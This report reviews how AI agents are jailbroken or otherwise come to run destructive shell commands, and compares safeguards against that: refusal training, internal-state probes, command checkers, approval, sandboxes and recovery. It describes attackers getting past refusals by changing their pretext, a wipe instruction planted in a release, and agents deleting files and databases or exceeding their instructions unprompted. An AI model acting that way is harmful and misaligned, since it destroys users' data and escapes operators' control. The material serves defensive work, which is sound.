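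This explanation is based on AWS's own inspection. Outsiders could in principle check it, because copies that people had already installed still contained the code. How the attacker got in is less clear. AWS blames an access token with overly broad permissions, but the attacker told the news site 404 Media that Amazon had granted administrator rights after a request from a new account. CyberInsider reports that a researcher found no trace of that request in GitHub's records.

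If AWS is right, the code failed before the agent received the prompt. The case then shows that someone tried to make an agent wipe computers and got the instruction into an official release, but not whether the model would have refused or how much its commands would have destroyed.

### No confirmed wipe or fork bomb

None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of someone jailbreaking an agent into running a fork bomb or a deliberate wipe. It is unlikely that this is because agents can't run such commands, since Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly all the tasks in CUAHarm, which include launching a fork bomb.

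Attackers' motives probably explain more. Thieves and spies want data, and destroying a machine would alert the victim and end their access. Anthropic's simulated example of a GTG-2002 attack summary lists destroying backups and encrypting the network as options, but the attacker threatened to publish data instead. An employee with a grudge might prefer deletion, but the employer may keep the incident private.

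Some harm involving AI agents did not result from jailbreak-style requests. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the accidental loss of a company's database, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the accidental loss of some 48,000 files. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR (2026) investigated, agents exceeded their instructions unprompted.

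### Why incidents give no success rate

Incident reports rarely give full counts of successful attacks or of attempts, so they usually can't be used to calculate a success rate. If investigators confirm five successful attacks, the rate is 50% if attackers tried ten times and 0.05% if they tried 10,000 times. Attackers have little reason to announce their failures, and a refused request leaves no damage for a victim to discover.

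Developers can see some of the failures in their own records, but they publish selected cases. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also analysed a larger collection of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its automated safeguards or investigators had caught all of them. The collection would therefore miss any case in which a pretext fooled both the model and the monitoring.

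Logs from the attackers themselves avoid this dependence on the developer, but they over-represent careless attackers. The security group Cisco Talos studied prompt histories that hackers using programs such as Claude Code and Cursor had accidentally exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers easily got past the models' safeguards. Anyone who gave up after one refusal is less likely to have left such a history on an exposed server.

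The OALABS sessions come closest to a complete record because they include blocks as well as successes. Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions don't establish a refusal rate below 1%, because a session can contain many requests and some of this attacker's were harmless, including one asking Claude to help with his CV. The count may also leave out refusals that the model wrote in an ordinary reply, and it covers only one person's attempts.

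Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations that used its Fable or Mythos models, and points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may be why it found none, but attackers may also have used other models that were easier to obtain, or escaped detection.

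## What prevents a harmful command or limits its damage?

Attackers who used agents to break into organisations mostly got past refusals by changing the story they told the model. A new story has no effect on a file permission or a process limit, so a company server needs both safeguards that depend on the model and safeguards that do not. The model's training may first lead it to refuse a harmful request. If it does not refuse, any checks on its commands, the user's approval and the limits of the operating system may still block the command or limit its damage. If all of these fail, the owner has to repair the damage.

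### Refusal training and safety prompts

A refusal can protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, because a command the model never issues does no harm. But if a different wording gets the model to comply, the earlier refusal protects none of them.

Developers also train coding agents not to destroy data by mistake. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex explains that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. The agent has to decide what to delete, and a bad guess can erase someone's work or corrupt a code repository. OpenAI therefore trained the model to avoid such actions. The earlier GPT-5.2-Codex system card (OpenAI, 2025) also listed avoiding them as a safeguard, along with a sandbox and limits on network access.

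In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic browsing and office settings. In a later note in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

This training mainly protects integrity and availability against misunderstandings. If an employee tells the agent exactly which colleague's project to erase, the request is clear, and the model has to recognise it as harmful. OpenAI trains for that separately. In 2025, it added a more detailed policy and new training data so that codex-1, the model behind its new Codex agent, would refuse to develop malware. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

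Operators can't retrain a rented model, but they can easily add a safety prompt, as in the GAP benchmark. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety reminder on three small open models that worked through a command line. The reminder lowered the average attack success rate from 86% to 65%, so most attacks still worked.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Agent MechSuits* is mainly about a stronger method, which changes the model's internal state while it works. Gupta and colleagues had restored a refusal signal in models that wrote tool calls, but nobody ran those calls. Luo and colleagues worked with agents that ran real commands in Ubuntu containers, and checked for danger before every step.

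At one layer of the model, the internal state h is a list of numbers. A simple classifier, called a probe, estimates the probability that the agent's next step is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe flags the step, the software adds an amount α to the ten numbers that best separate harmful from harmless steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tries different values of α and scores each resulting action from 0 to 10 for safety (s) and usefulness (u). The agent takes the action with the highest value of 0.6s + 0.4u, so a perfectly safe but useless action, which scores 6, ranks above a fully useful but completely unsafe one, which scores 4.

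The test set had 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks. The researchers trained the probe on about 60% of them and tested it on the rest, where it labelled 95% to 99% of steps correctly. The table gives percentages before and after they switched on the full method.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Garbled output | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 → 16.7 | 2.4 → 28.3 | 95.7 |
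| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.3 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 13.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9 → 14.3 | 0.0 → 14.3 | 93.2 |

(Garbled output repeats itself or breaks off in mid-sentence. The last column covers only tasks that the agent completed without the safeguard.)

The drop in successful attacks is large, but the scoring overstates it. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to call a response safe if the agent either showed awareness of danger or did nothing harmful. An agent that voiced a concern and then ran the command anyway would count as safe, and LITMUS and GAP both found agents that refuse in words but still act. The samples are also small, as the success rates are consistent with about 42, 23 and 14 steps for the three models.

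It isn't clear how much it matters which ten numbers are changed. When Luo and colleagues changed ten random numbers instead, the success rate still fell to 26% for both Llama and Qwen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still picking the best of several actions in that test, so some of the protection may come from having a capable model choose the action.

The method acts before a command runs, so in principle it protects all three properties. But the probe did not reliably flag instructions an attacker had planted in material the agent read. Each flagged step also took about eight rounds of search, and the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

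### Checking a command before it runs

A separate program can inspect each command without changing the model. One such program, CARE (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), inspects Linux shell commands in three stages.

It first rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and decoding simple disguises, without running anything. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the kind of operation, the files it touches, its match with 139 known risky patterns, and its structure. The total is:

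score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model. In one example, a command would have started a hidden program whenever the shell closed. Its total score was 0.18 because only the operation score, at 0.60, was above zero. The language model classified the command as an attempt to gain lasting access and blocked it.

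The main test set has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack simulations, and from RedCode. Liu and colleagues added 12 well-known attacks, including fork bombs. They compared CARE with several other guards.

| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
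| 22 fixed patterns | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.2% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| CARE without a language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

A user would not notice even a 2.3-millisecond delay. The language model had to judge only 23 of the 549 commands, and its only benefit here was letting three harmless file transfers through.

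CARE did less well on commands written by an agent. Liu and colleagues gave RedCode's harmful requests to Qwen3-Coder-30B and ran the 600 resulting commands in a Docker container. Without a guard, 74.8% of them ran successfully. The version of CARE without a language model reduced this to 37.3%. The full version, which uses a language model as a judge, reduced it only to 52.5%, because the judge approved commands that the fixed rules had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may explain why it approved them. These rates count any command that passed the guard and ran, so they are a rough measure of harm.

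The rules cover secrets, changes to protected files, destruction and resource abuse, so CARE addresses all three properties, but it missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands in the main test. It checks each command separately, without the user's request or the conversation, so it treats deleting a folder in the agent's ordinary workspace the same whether the folder holds old logs or a colleague's project. For the same reason, it can miss a deletion split into routine-looking steps.

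Hand-written lists of permitted commands have similar limits. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial agent products that an IBM team tried to break into in 2025. One product permitted only listed commands and banned certain options. The list failed because some permitted programs could do far more than the product's developers had expected.

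### User approval

The framework can also ask a person to approve a command before running it. This protects integrity and availability against an agent's mistakes if the person reads and understands the command. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that approval fatigue makes people grant more access than a task needs. Confidentiality is harder to protect this way, because a command that reads a configuration file looks ordinary even if the file contains a password.

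The IBM team found that developers at one company interpreted approval even more broadly, arguing that anyone who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But the report could contain instructions that the agent processed but the person who tagged it never saw.

When a user wants to cause damage, requiring approval helps only if someone else has to give it, such as the owner of the files. A company might reasonably require this approval for deleting shared folders on its server, but not for every command.

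### Separate accounts, read-only files and limits

The operating system can restrict a command regardless of how the model, the user or a guard judged it. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted user whose actions the system has to contain, even when someone has manipulated the model. For an agent on a company server, an administrator could combine the following restrictions.

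| Restriction | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Confidentiality and integrity of files that the account cannot open | Every file that the agent needs for its work |
| Read-only files | Integrity | Copying the contents |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Confidentiality, and other people's machines | Secrets shown in the chat or sent to a permitted address |
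| Caps on processes, memory and disk | Availability | Files that a small command can read or delete |

The agent's account should have no access to the payroll folder if maintenance doesn't require it. If the agent only needs to read the server's settings, the administrator can make them read-only. The agent then needs write access to little more than the logs and a temporary folder, and a disk quota keeps that folder from filling the server's disk.

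If the agent uses one account for everybody, an employee can still get it to do things the employee isn't allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Eykholt and colleagues recommend basing access on who is asking and which data is involved. If the agent runs each task with the requester's own rights, file permissions block a request to delete someone else's project, however persuasive its wording.

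A resource cap would limit the damage from the earlier fork bomb. Suppose the administrator limits the agent's account to 256 processes. Since 2⁸ = 256, a bomb that starts with one process reaches the cap after eight doublings, or 0.8 seconds at a tenth of a second each. Every further attempt to start a process fails. The copies occupy less than 1% of a process table with 32,768 places, and at one megabyte each they need 256 megabytes of memory instead of 32 gigabytes.

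If a command keeps copying itself, a cap on the account's processes keeps the rest of the machine working, so an administrator can log in with another account and end the copies. The copies may still use a lot of processor time as they try to multiply, so the administrator should cap that too. The agent probably stops being useful, because its framework can't start a new process for the next command. If several employees share the agent, a process cap for each task would protect them better than a single cap on the account. The cap should be high enough for legitimate work, because a large software build can start many processes at once.

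### What a container leaves exposed

A container combines many of these restrictions, and using one was enough to defeat every attack on BashAgent. The container keeps commands away from files outside it, but the agent has to be able to use the files inside. If someone copies the payroll folder into the container, the agent can read, change or delete it. If the container holds a password for another system, anyone who persuades the agent to reveal it can log in to that system from anywhere, and the container has no control over what happens there.

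Eykholt and colleagues found this problem in both products they tested. One product's container could reach the company's cloud storage, which held copies of users' repositories. The other contained certificates and the addresses of internal services, and it kept data between sessions, so one user might have found another's files. Both allowed connections to outside machines, which an intruder could have used to take the data out.

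NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper for OpenClaw, stores credentials outside the container, where the agent cannot read them directly. This protects the credentials, but an agent may still be able to delete records from a database it can use through an intermediary.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents with attacks that came either from another person who could message the agent or from a malicious skill. They tried each attack up to three times. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox, for example with attempts to read stored credentials or overwrite the agent's own code. The others tested controls such as separation between users, network limits and logs.

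| Agent | Sandbox | Sandbox attacks that worked | Other attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off by default | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | Off by default, switched on for the test | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

(Some attacks did not apply to IronClaw and Nanobot because they lacked the feature in question.)

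The sandboxes protected the machine fairly well and the users' data poorly. In all four agents, one user could extract data from another user's session, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to outsiders. A stronger sandbox would not fix this, because the agent handles both users' conversations on the same side of the sandbox boundary. Preventing these leaks requires separate sessions for each user and a filter on outgoing messages.

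### Default settings

A sandbox that the user has to switch on protects few people. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended settings because they expected typical users to do the same. Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off by default because the sandbox works only on Linux.

Hosted products can be stricter. When OpenAI introduced the cloud version of Codex in 2025, it ran each task in its own container and cut off internet access after setup. That protects the user's own computer and makes data theft harder, but an agent without internet access can't look anything up or download a missing component. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, OpenAI warned that turning on internet access risks prompt injection and leaked credentials, and advised users to limit the agent to trusted addresses.

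Codex also has a command-line version that runs on the user's own computer. In July 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collected reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting data in this version. One user lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup, and another lost a production database when the agent decided to run destructive tests. None of the users had asked for the damage. Vaughan claims that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, which has no sandbox, and that none happened in modes that use a sandbox or require approval.

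We would expect that if the sandbox works, but a handful of public complaints isn't enough to establish a failure rate. People who choose full access may also give the agent riskier jobs. A sandbox that guards only local files would not have protected a remote database if the agent had a network connection and the password.

According to an unsigned 0dev summary, OpenAI responded to the deletions with stricter automatic checks on deletion commands, further safety training and an instruction to Codex not to reuse certain system settings. If that is accurate, OpenAI treated the deletions as a problem for several safeguards to address, even though the users had switched off the sandbox.

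### Recovery

Recovery can restore integrity and availability after the other safeguards fail. The quickest way is to restore a snapshot, a saved state of the whole machine. Pirch and colleagues ran each agent on a virtual machine and returned it to a clean snapshot before every test, which undid deleted files, altered settings and planted programs. An owner who does this after an attack also loses any legitimate work done since the snapshot.

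Snapshots and backups can't undo a leak, because a stranger who has received the payroll file still has it. A snapshot also doesn't undo changes to other systems, such as a cloud database that the agent emptied.

The owner also has to find out what happened, which requires a log the agent can't alter. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents and found that an attacker could tamper with the log files of all but Nanobot. They recommend logs that programs can add to but not rewrite. In the IBM tests, the company's monitoring did not flag the intrusions because the activity came from trusted internal services. Eykholt and colleagues add that the products did not always record the agent's reasoning and actions, so investigators might see that a file was deleted without learning which request led to it.

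### The cost to administrators and security testers

Administrators routinely delete files, stop services and change permissions, so a safeguard that reacts to these operations can interrupt them many times a day. Luo and colleagues examined the errors of AGrail, a guardrail that uses a language model to check an agent's actions, and found that false alarms far outnumbered missed attacks. AGrail often flagged the agent for reading error logs, counting files or deleting files that the user had specifically asked it to delete.

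The false alarms add up over a long task. In a test by Liu and colleagues with 300 harmless tasks and up to five turns each, Granite Guardian blocked 529 commands, and the share of tasks completed fell from 65% to 49%. CARE blocked four commands and left the share unchanged.

CARE would probably block more of an administrator's harmless commands than its main test suggests. Using the 0.9% false alarm rate from that test, Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE stops 76 of them and wrongly blocks about 90 harmless ones. On other samples of harmless commands, the rate was between 8% and 13%, which would mean 800 to 1,300 wrongly blocked commands. The researchers drew those samples from a pool that deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. The higher rates are therefore too pessimistic for ordinary programming, but they may be closer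 to the truth for system maintenance, where such commands are common.

A different drawback of sandboxes is that they can block legitimate work. A programming agent can do most of its work inside one project folder, but a maintenance agent has to change the system itself. An administrator may have to give the maintenance agent broad rights and rely more on snapshots, logs and a second person's approval for the most destructive operations. Detailed permissions also take skill to set up. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's rules apply at several overlapping levels and are so complex that users might misconfigure or weaken them.

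Security testers can often work on disposable machines, so a sandbox interferes little with their work. Refusal training affects them more directly because their requests resemble an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in 2025, when it wrote that protection against malware should not impede legitimate work with similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system. According to Notebookcheck, the extra checks that run alongside Astra can slow down harmless activity by mistaking it for misuse.

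OpenAI at first limited advanced security work with Astra to a group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Criminals have repeatedly told agents they were authorised testers, and a model usually can't check that claim from a chat. A provider that verifies people before giving them access can refuse fewer requests from real testers without trusting everyone who claims to be one. However, limiting access puts small security teams outside the group at a disadvantage.
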